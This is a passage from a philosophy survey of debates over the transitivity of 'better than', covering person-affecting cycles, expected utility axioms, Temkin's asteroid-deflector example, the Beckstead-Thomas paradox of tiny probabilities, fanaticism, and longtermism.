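An onlooker with no decision to make would still care who is at which level in these cases, which is evidence that person-affecting reasons bear on more than action. But the cases require infinite populations. If a finite population has the same distribution of levels in two outcomes, it is impossible for everyone to be worse off in one than in the other. Voorhoeve thinks that we should not trust our intuitions about infinitely many people in Heaven or Hell, and that such cases are of little use for testing principles of distribution. Kagan, who otherwise keeps transitivity, is more worried,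 and in *The Costs of Transitivity* he calls one example involving infinity "particularly troubling".

### Is transitivity part of what "better" means?

Huemer thinks transitivity is true by definition. He argues that "x is better than y" just means that x has a higher degree of goodness than y, and that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone, as its height is. He allows that a concept could work the way Temkin describes, but he does not think goodness does.

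Huemer's argument assumes the Internal Aspects View, on which how good a thing is depends only on the thing itself, and he presents this as a fact about the concept of goodness. Temkin agrees that transitivity follows from that view, so the argument will persuade only people who already understand goodness as Huemer does.

Kraut suggests why transitivity might seem more certain than it is. Whether A is better than B and whether B is better than A are questions about the same pair, so the same standards apply to both, which is why "better than" has to be asymmetric. Three options form three pairs, and different standards might matter for each. The phrase "all things considered" makes this possibility easy to miss, because it sounds as if it must refer to the same things every time.

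### Redescribing the options

Voorhoeve accepts that an outcome's goodness may depend on the alternatives but denies that this threatens transitivity. Suppose we can do only one of the following:

- cure one young person of a terminal illness
- save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment
- save several billion people from a very slight impairment.

On a view Voorhoeve finds plausible, people's claims to help count only if they are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The 10,000 claims involving considerable impairments are strong enough to count against one death, and together they outweigh it. The billions of claims involving slight impairments count against the considerable impairments and outweigh them, but they do not count when someone's life is at stake. So the slight impairments take priority over the considerable ones, the considerable ones over the death,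 and the death over the slight ones.

Voorhoeve's solution is to describe the options more fully, so that helping the billions when their claims count is a different option from helping them when their claims do not count. The four resulting options can then be ranked, from highest to lowest: helping the billions when their claims count, helping the 10,000, saving the life, and helping the billions when their claims do not count. If all three groups need help, we should help the 10,000.

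Temkin objects that redescribing options may destroy what makes transitivity so useful, which is that it lets us compare options two at a time, as a car buyer might. He argues that this shortcut works only if each option stays the same throughout. Voorhoeve replies that pairwise comparisons still work once we know all the options, and that transitivity matters mainly because it prevents cases where every option is worse than some other option.

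Both of them have a point. Voorhoeve's method avoids dead ends, but it requires us to know all the options before we can describe any of them, so it would not help someone who comes across them one at a time without knowing what else will turn up. The method also needs limits, since enough redescription could remove any cycle. Voorhoeve allows a description to include only features that the moral view in question treats as grounds for choice.

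Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* (2016), instead treats "better than" as a relation that holds relative to a list of options. Like Roberts, he takes Temkin to mean that whether A is better than B can depend on which options are available. The natural test of transitivity is then whether it holds while the list stays the same. Temkin's examples do not show that transitivity fails this test, because he changes the list from one comparison to the next.

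The populations above illustrate Handfield's point. One simple way to apply the Narrow Person-Affecting View is to add how far the A people fall below their best possible level to how much the outcome harms the people it creates. This method gives all of Temkin's verdicts when only two outcomes are available. When I, IV, V and VI are all available, I has a loss of 100 per person, because the A people could have been at 1100. IV has a loss of 300, because the C people could have been at 1100. V and VI also have losses of 300, because the A people are at 800. So I is best, the other three are equally good, and there is no cycle.

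But IV was better than I when those were the only two options, and now I is better than IV. Handfield argues against Temkin that if value is comparative, we have no reason in advance to be confident that such reversals never happen. Temkin insists on asymmetry only within a single context, so a defender of transitivity can likewise insist on transitivity only within a single context.

This reply is strong against the population cases but weaker against the torture series, because someone could consider the whole series at once and still make the same cyclic judgements. Handfield also thinks that if value is comparative and we keep transitivity, we will probably have to accept that some options are incommensurable. He considers this a much less serious drawback, since many philosophers already accept it.

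### Cycles without comparative value

So far the debate has rested on the assumption that the Internal Aspects View guarantees transitivity. Persson denied this in the 2014 symposium, and both he and Parfit rejected representing goodness with numbers. Temkin doubted that anyone could develop a coherent alternative.

Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, still represents each outcome's value with fixed numbers, but uses more than one. He imagines a hundred populations. The first has 10¹¹ people at level 100, the second has 10¹² people at level 99, and so on down to 10¹¹⁰ people at level 1. Each population's value consists of two numbers, its average well-being and its total. If two averages differ by less than 99, the population with the higher total is better. Otherwise, the one with the higher average is better. Each population after the first is then better than the one before it,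 but the first is better than the last. No population's value changes from one comparison to another, and the rule is not vague.

Person-affecting principles can produce a cycle in the same way. World A contains Alan at 10 and Chico at 5, World B contains Alan at 5 and Betty at 20, and World C contains Betty at 5 and Chico at 20. Suppose one world is better than another if, among the people who exist in both, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Then A is better than B because Alan fares better in it, B is better than C because Betty does, and C is better than A because Chico does. Each world's value is a fixed list of how well each person fares, with a gap for anyone who does not exist there.

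One could restate these models in Temkin's terms by saying that a world's value changes with the alternative. Muñoz prefers fixed lists because World B is good for Betty whatever the alternative is. Both approaches produce a cycle, so rejecting the Essentially Comparative View is not enough to save transitivity. Defenders of transitivity also have to show that everything good about an outcome fits on a single scale, which Huemer assumes when he writes of higher and lower "degrees" of goodness.

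Some philosophers think cycles would count against the objectivity of value. Parfit told Temkin that his arguments, if sound, were the most sceptical challenge to moral realism since David Hume's. Goldman argues against objective values in *Intransitivity, Essential Comparativeness, and Objective Value* (2020). Part of the argument is that many subjective states have intransitive orderings, while attempts to show the same of intrinsic objective properties fail.

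Handfield uses an invented relation to suggest that objective comparisons can form a cycle. One thing is "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Take three objects that are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds. The 11-inch object is more ertnog than the 12-inch one, and the 12-inch one is more ertnog than the 13-inch one, because in each case the shorter object is heavier. But the 13-inch object is more ertnog than the 11-inch one because it is two inches taller. The comparisons form a cycle even though height and weight are objective. Temkin makes a similar point about reasons by comparing his cycles to moral dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a mother can save only one of her two children. Someone who thinks that either choice would be wrong can still believe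 that she has real and powerful reasons to save each child.

### Three teams and a fireplace

Temkin notes that three baseball teams can beat one another in a circle without each being better than the next, because a league ranks teams by their results against everyone. Kraut asks what happens if the league has only three teams. A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because it plans its strategy with statistics. Kraut thinks there is a lot to be said for calling A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. But one could also say that the teams are equally good, since each wins half its games. Kraut adds that someone who had to buy one of them could use a second-best test, such as which team scores the most runs. If such tests are usually available, cycles would be unwelcome but would not prevent practical reasoning.

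Kraut is much less convinced that cycles occur in ordinary life, and blames Temkin's trouble over the fireplace on missing information. He adds that if Temkin had simply bought one of the fireplaces, nobody would have criticised him for failing to notice that every option was worse than another. When options seem to form a cycle, Kraut thinks, it is reasonable to keep examining them until they fall into an order. Muñoz shows that the example would not favour the Essentially Comparative View even if the cycle were real. Comfort could determine which option is better when prices differ by $300 or $800, and price could determine it when they differ by $1,100. Each option would keep the same price and level of comfort whichever option it was compared with, as the objects in Handfield's example keep their height and weight.

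## Expected utility theory and its use in effective altruism

The options so far have mostly come without risk, such as a fireplace for $800 or two years of torture. Most real choices are gambles. To rank them, expected utility theory assigns each possible result a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds everything up:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

For example, a drug with a 9/10 chance of a result worth 50 and a 1/10 chance of a result worth nothing has an expected utility of 45, so it ranks above a drug that is certain to produce a result worth 40.

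Defenders of the theory usually derive this formula from a few axioms about how a rational person ranks gambles. One is transitivity, which rules out A being better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. If that were possible, A's utility would have to be higher than itself. Another is completeness, the axiom that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Utilities are numbers, and of any two numbers, one is higher or they are equal, so two options that can't be ranked this way can't both have a utility.

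The *continuity* axiom determines how far apart the utilities are. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C must be equally as good as B. If A's utility is set at 1 and C's at 0, B's utility is the probability of A in that gamble. The independence axiom, which allows the formula to add results together, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.

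Temkin thinks that rejecting transitivity would mean abandoning or substantially revising decision theory, game theory and much of modern economics. That gives people a reason to keep transitivity, and so, as Voorhoeve explains, chapter 8 of *Rethinking the Good* also challenges completeness and continuity. Voorhoeve agrees with Temkin that rationality does not require completeness. Someone might find a career in law neither better nor worse than a career in music. If the two were exactly equal, an extra dollar of salary would make law the better choice, but it plainly doesn't.

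### Risking a good life for a dollar a year

Temkin takes his case against continuity from the philosopher Peter Vallentyne. It involves three lives: a long, healthy life on $1,000,001 a year, the same life on $1,000,000 a year, and a short life in poverty. Continuity implies that some gamble between the best life and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one for certain. Temkin objects that rationality cannot require anyone to risk an awful life for such a small improvement.

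Call the three utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from best to worst, and let p be the probability of the best life. The gamble is exactly as good as the middle life when

p·u₁ + (1 − p)·u₃ = u₂, so p = (u₂ − u₃)/(u₁ − u₃).

Suppose the short life has a utility of 0, the life on $1,000,000 has 100, and the extra dollar adds a ten-millionth of a unit. Then p is 100/100.0000001, so the chance of the short life is about one in a billion. If the dollar adds less utility, the acceptable risk is smaller. Anyone who rejects continuity here has to hold that no risk of the short life is small enough to accept for the extra dollar, not even one in a billion billion. Yet people drive across town to save a few dollars, though the risk of a fatal crash is far greater than one in a billion.

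Voorhoeve's first reply to Temkin is that risk can change the results. If the gamble makes someone anxious, its best result is a life on $1,000,001 a year plus a period of anxiety, which may be worse than the life on $1,000,000. Refusing the gamble would then be rational and wouldn't violate continuity. This reply doesn't help if someone else runs the gamble in secret, since nobody would be anxious. His second, more general reply is that the chance of the awful life can be as close to zero as one likes, and our intuitions about such tiny probabilities are probably very unreliable.

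Temkin had already attacked continuity in his 2001 paper, using an argument somewhat like the torture series. Most people accept "continuity for easy cases", in which a chance of a small gain makes up for a risk of a small loss. The argument applies this to a row of lives that get worse in small, equal steps. The second life is as good as an even chance of the first or the third, and the third is as good as an even chance of the second or the fourth. Together, these comparisons imply that the second life is as good as a 2/3 chance of the first and a 1/3 chance of the fourth. Continuing along the row leads to a gamble in which a chance of a small gain makes up for a risk of a huge loss. Someone who rejects that gamble must apparently give up continuity for easy cases, transitivity, or the principle that lets us substitute equally good options for each other.

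Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* (2005), found a flaw in Temkin's proof but showed that a better one is possible. Karsten Klint Jensen, in *Unacceptable risks and the continuity axiom* (2012), argues that the trilemma does not arise, because a proof can rely only on the order of the outcomes, whereas Temkin appeals to the size of the gains and losses. Jensen also thinks Temkin combines two incompatible ideas of how value adds up. On either idea alone, Jensen argues, one of the conflicting principles is no longer plausible, so the result is only a corollary of expected utility theory.

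The conflict still matters to anyone who wants to reject continuity only in extreme cases. Stefánsson (2021), in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, considers someone who wants as much as possible of some continuous quantity, such as lifetime income. Given transitivity and a weak principle about trade-offs, that person cannot accept continuity in the easy cases and reject it in the extreme ones. However, Stefánsson also explores an even weaker continuity condition that fits the intuition against extreme gambles.

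### Money pumps

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and you own C. You pay a dollar to exchange C for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. You now own C again and have three dollars less.

Voorhoeve, who defends transitivity on other grounds, sympathizes with Temkin's view that this does not make you irrational. Kraut adds that we have good practical reasons to dislike cycles, but that doesn't make them impossible. He advises anyone who faces one to stop paying for exchanges and accept that, whatever they choose, another option was better. This is painful, but he thinks it is only a somewhat worse version of having to choose between two equally good options.

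Kraut proposes a second-best test for the three baseball teams. An employer whose preferred criteria rank three job candidates in a circle could use the same kind of test, as could a charitable foundation choosing between three grants. The foundation could also assign utilities based on the test and apply the formula, but those utilities would no longer measure how good the outcomes are.

### The asteroid deflector

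Many effective altruists compare projects by expected value. Much of their early work was on global poverty and health, but many now focus on *existential risks*, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential.

In *Being Good in a World of Need*, Temkin uses an invented example to show what this method can imply. A project called Poverty Elimination is certain to help 100 million people. Each of them would live for 75 years at level 100 with the project, but only 15 years at level −50, which is worse than not living at all, without it. Each person therefore gains 7,500 + 750 = 8,250 units, for a total of 825 billion.

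The alternative is Asteroid Deflector. The chance that an asteroid destroys all life in a given year is 1 in 50 million, or about 1 in 250,000 over the next 200 years. The deflector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so it raises humanity's chance of survival by 1 in 250 million. If humanity survives, Temkin supposes a 9/10 chance that 100 billion people at a time will live at level 200 for 500 million years. That future has an expected value of 9,000 billion billion units, so the deflector's expected value is 1/250,000,000 of that, or 36,000 billion units. This is more than 43 times the expected value of poverty relief.

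More money then becomes available, but engineers find a 1/20 chance that a crucial part of the deflector will fail. A backup machine would guard against this. When still more money becomes available, they find that the backup has a 1/2 chance of failing and needs its own backup.

| Project | Chance that it saves humanity | Expected value (billions of units) |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty Elimination | – | 825 |
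| Asteroid Deflector | 1 in 250 million | 36,000 |
| Backup Machine One | 1 in 5 billion | 1,800 |
| Backup Machine Two | 1 in 10 billion | 900 |

Poverty relief has lower expected utility than the deflector or either of the first two backups. A third backup, against another 1/2 chance of failure, would be worth only 450 billion, so poverty relief would then come first. Temkin thinks that funding the deflector first would be a mistake, and that funding each backup would make it worse. In his view, expected utility theory is "a tool, nothing more", which can guide a decision but shouldn't settle it. The calculation is correct about expected utility, but it doesn't determine how much weight expected utility deserves.

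Temkin thinks there is good reason to spend significant resources on reducing existential risk, and he has argued elsewhere that it is very important for good lives to continue far into the future.

Nick Beckstead, an effective altruist whose doctoral thesis Temkin supervised, replied in correspondence that the deflector might be among the least effective ways to reduce existential risk. Effective altruists believe that work on nuclear weapons policy, artificial intelligence and threats to liberal democracy has expected returns thousands or millions of times higher. If a project were a million times more likely than the deflector to save humanity, its chance of doing so would be 1 in 250, which is not negligible. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, thinks careful work on global catastrophes can save lives more cheaply than the Against Malaria Foundation, even if we count only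 deaths in the next hundred years.

If MacAskill is right, the case for that work doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or the distant future. Temkin accepts that this would be important. But he points out that, by the same reasoning, once donors had paid for all the better projects, they should still fund the deflector before helping the poor. So Beckstead's reply is a good answer about what to fund now, but it doesn't defend the principle.

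The example also assumes that creating happy people makes an outcome better, which the Narrow Person-Affecting View denies, and that utility rises in proportion to total well-being. A believer in expected utility theory could reject either assumption. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) distinguishes expected *value* theory, which adds up the value of the possible outcomes, from expected *utility* theory, which allows utility to rise more and more slowly as value increases and even to have an upper limit. If the utility of the golden future were less than 250 million times that of poverty relief, the formula would favour poverty relief. So Temkin's target is really the use of expected total well-being, which many effective altruists rely on.

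The four expected values in the example form a transitive ranking, and so does Temkin's preference for helping the poor first. His objection is that we should not always choose the option with the highest expected value. The spectrum arguments raise a more basic doubt about whether we can give outcomes numbers that match how good they are. Someone could accept either objection without the other.

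### Fifty thousand trades

A paradox that began in Beckstead's thesis links the two objections. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are dying and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks worthwhile. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that works less than one time in 10²¹, and you die that night.

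This series has the same structure as the one from torture to mosquito bites, with probability in place of the intensity of pain. Beckstead and Thomas see an advantage in this. It is hard to say what a scale of well-being measures, but probability has a well-understood scale with no natural boundary between high and low. They show that any theory about the value of gambles must have at least one of these features:

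- *Recklessness*: for any guaranteed payoff, however good, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff at that probability is better than the guaranteed one.
- *Timidity*: in some cases, no finite increase in a payoff can make up for a slight drop in its probability, however strictly we define "slight".
- *Non-transitivity*: "better than" is not transitive for gambles.

The proof starts with any guaranteed payoff. If timidity is false, we can always lower the probability slightly and increase the payoff enough to get a better gamble. A finite number of such steps takes the probability as close to zero as we like. If transitivity holds, the last gamble is better than the original payoff, so recklessness is true.

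Temkin's refusal to fund the deflector doesn't strictly reject recklessness, since he might fund it if the future were even bigger. But if he would refuse however big the future was, he has to accept either timidity or non-transitivity, which connects his doubts about expected value to his doubts about transitivity.

Timidity stops looking like common sense once one considers particular cases. Suppose a rescue scheme has a 1/10 chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it works. An improved version is just as likely to work and saves 10,000, except that in 1% of successes it saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 in the bad case, and so on. Each version seems clearly better than the one before. The thousandth improvement saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with probability 0.099 and nobody otherwise. A timid theory might imply that this is no better than the original 1/10 chance of saving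 1,000.

The simplest way to be timid is to put a cap on value or utility. As we saw, caps can make the value of having a child depend on facts about the ancient Egyptians. Beckstead and Thomas add that a theory with a cap can still favor long shots. In their example, people in a utopia have good evidence that past generations were happy too, but cannot exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. If the evidence is right, the world is already so close to the cap that helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, might therefore be better than one that helps everyone if the evidence is right.

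Someone who agrees with Temkin about the deflector might prefer to ignore very small probabilities. But then they have to decide what counts as one possibility. "Ten more happy years" may have a probability of 1/2, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability. If we describe the possibilities in that much detail, we end up ignoring all of them.

Recklessness has problems of its own. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite, even though every prize is finite. Whatever you won, exchanging it for another go would raise your expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas show that reckless theories face a similar problem even without expected utility theory. They also argue that, given some weak assumptions,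 reckless people would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. Such people might spend nearly everything they had on a hopeless search for infinite value instead of building a utopia.

Uncertainty about ethics makes recklessness harder to avoid. Some philosophers would apply expected utility theory to moral theories too, weighting each theory by how likely it is to be true. Under plausible conditions, a person's overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory. If any of those theories sets no upper limit on utility, neither does the sum, so anyone who gives a reckless theory even slight credence ends up reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that we could treat this as an objection to this approach to moral uncertainty.

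They leave the defence of non-transitivity to *Rethinking the Good* and the literature around it. They are not inclined to accept non-transitivity themselves, but they call greater confidence in it "a fair reaction", because they have found new problems for the other two options and none for this one.

Eric Schwitzgebel responded to the paper with a view close to Temkin's. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that we can then do without it, as people did for most of history. His argument is a good reason not to follow the formula in extreme cases, but it doesn't remove the paradox, because the devil's victim never uses the formula and gets into trouble just by accepting one attractive exchange after another.

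### In defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Wilkinson admits that preferring the research feels wrong to him too.

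But he thinks this feeling deserves little weight, because people reason badly about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. People who treat 1% as zero would see no point in the research.

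An argument like the devil's exchanges supports fanaticism, but Wilkinson concedes that one could escape the argument by denying that a bigger payoff can always make up for a slightly lower probability. He relies more on other arguments, including one about ancient Egypt. If we reject fanaticism, how we rank two gambles can depend on how much value there was in ancient Egypt, even though neither gamble affects it. Sometimes we would also have to decline to rank two gambles even though we knew how we would rank them once we learned more. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptian argument against objections from Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

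All this assumes transitivity. Wilkinson says in a footnote on Temkin that the best arguments against transitivity assume several independent kinds of value, whereas he is considering only theories with one. This restriction is reasonable, but it means his case for fanaticism doesn't apply to pluralists like Temkin. Even someone who believes in a single kind of value could doubt that "better than" is transitive for gambles, because ranking outcomes by total well-being doesn't determine how to weigh a bigger total against a smaller chance of getting it.

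In *Against anti‐fanaticism*, Tarsney (2024) argues that a fully general rejection of fanaticism conflicts with three principles: that "better than" never forms a cycle, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse than it is. His argument does not require full transitivity. Someone who thinks A is better than B and B better than C, but cannot compare A with C, violates transitivity without creating a cycle, and so does not escape the argument. An opponent of fanaticism who wants to keep the other two principles has to accept cycles, like those in Temkin's spectrum arguments.

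Work on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, has mostly developed without drawing on Temkin's cycles. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection by supporters and critics, cites *Rethinking the Good* but makes little use of its spectrum arguments. In her chapter, Katie Steele acknowledges that one could relax transitivity, but she keeps it when she asks what neutrality about creating people would mean for longtermism. The critics in the volume find other grounds for resisting arguments from large expected values. Emma Curran argues that we cannot simply add up the complaints of many future people to justify doing something otherwise wrong to people now. Charlotte Unruh denies that we have a duty to make the future go as well as possible, since beneficence leaves us some choice about whom to help and how much. Neither argument requires giving up transitivity,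 and either could justify helping Temkin's 100 million poor people before building the deflector.
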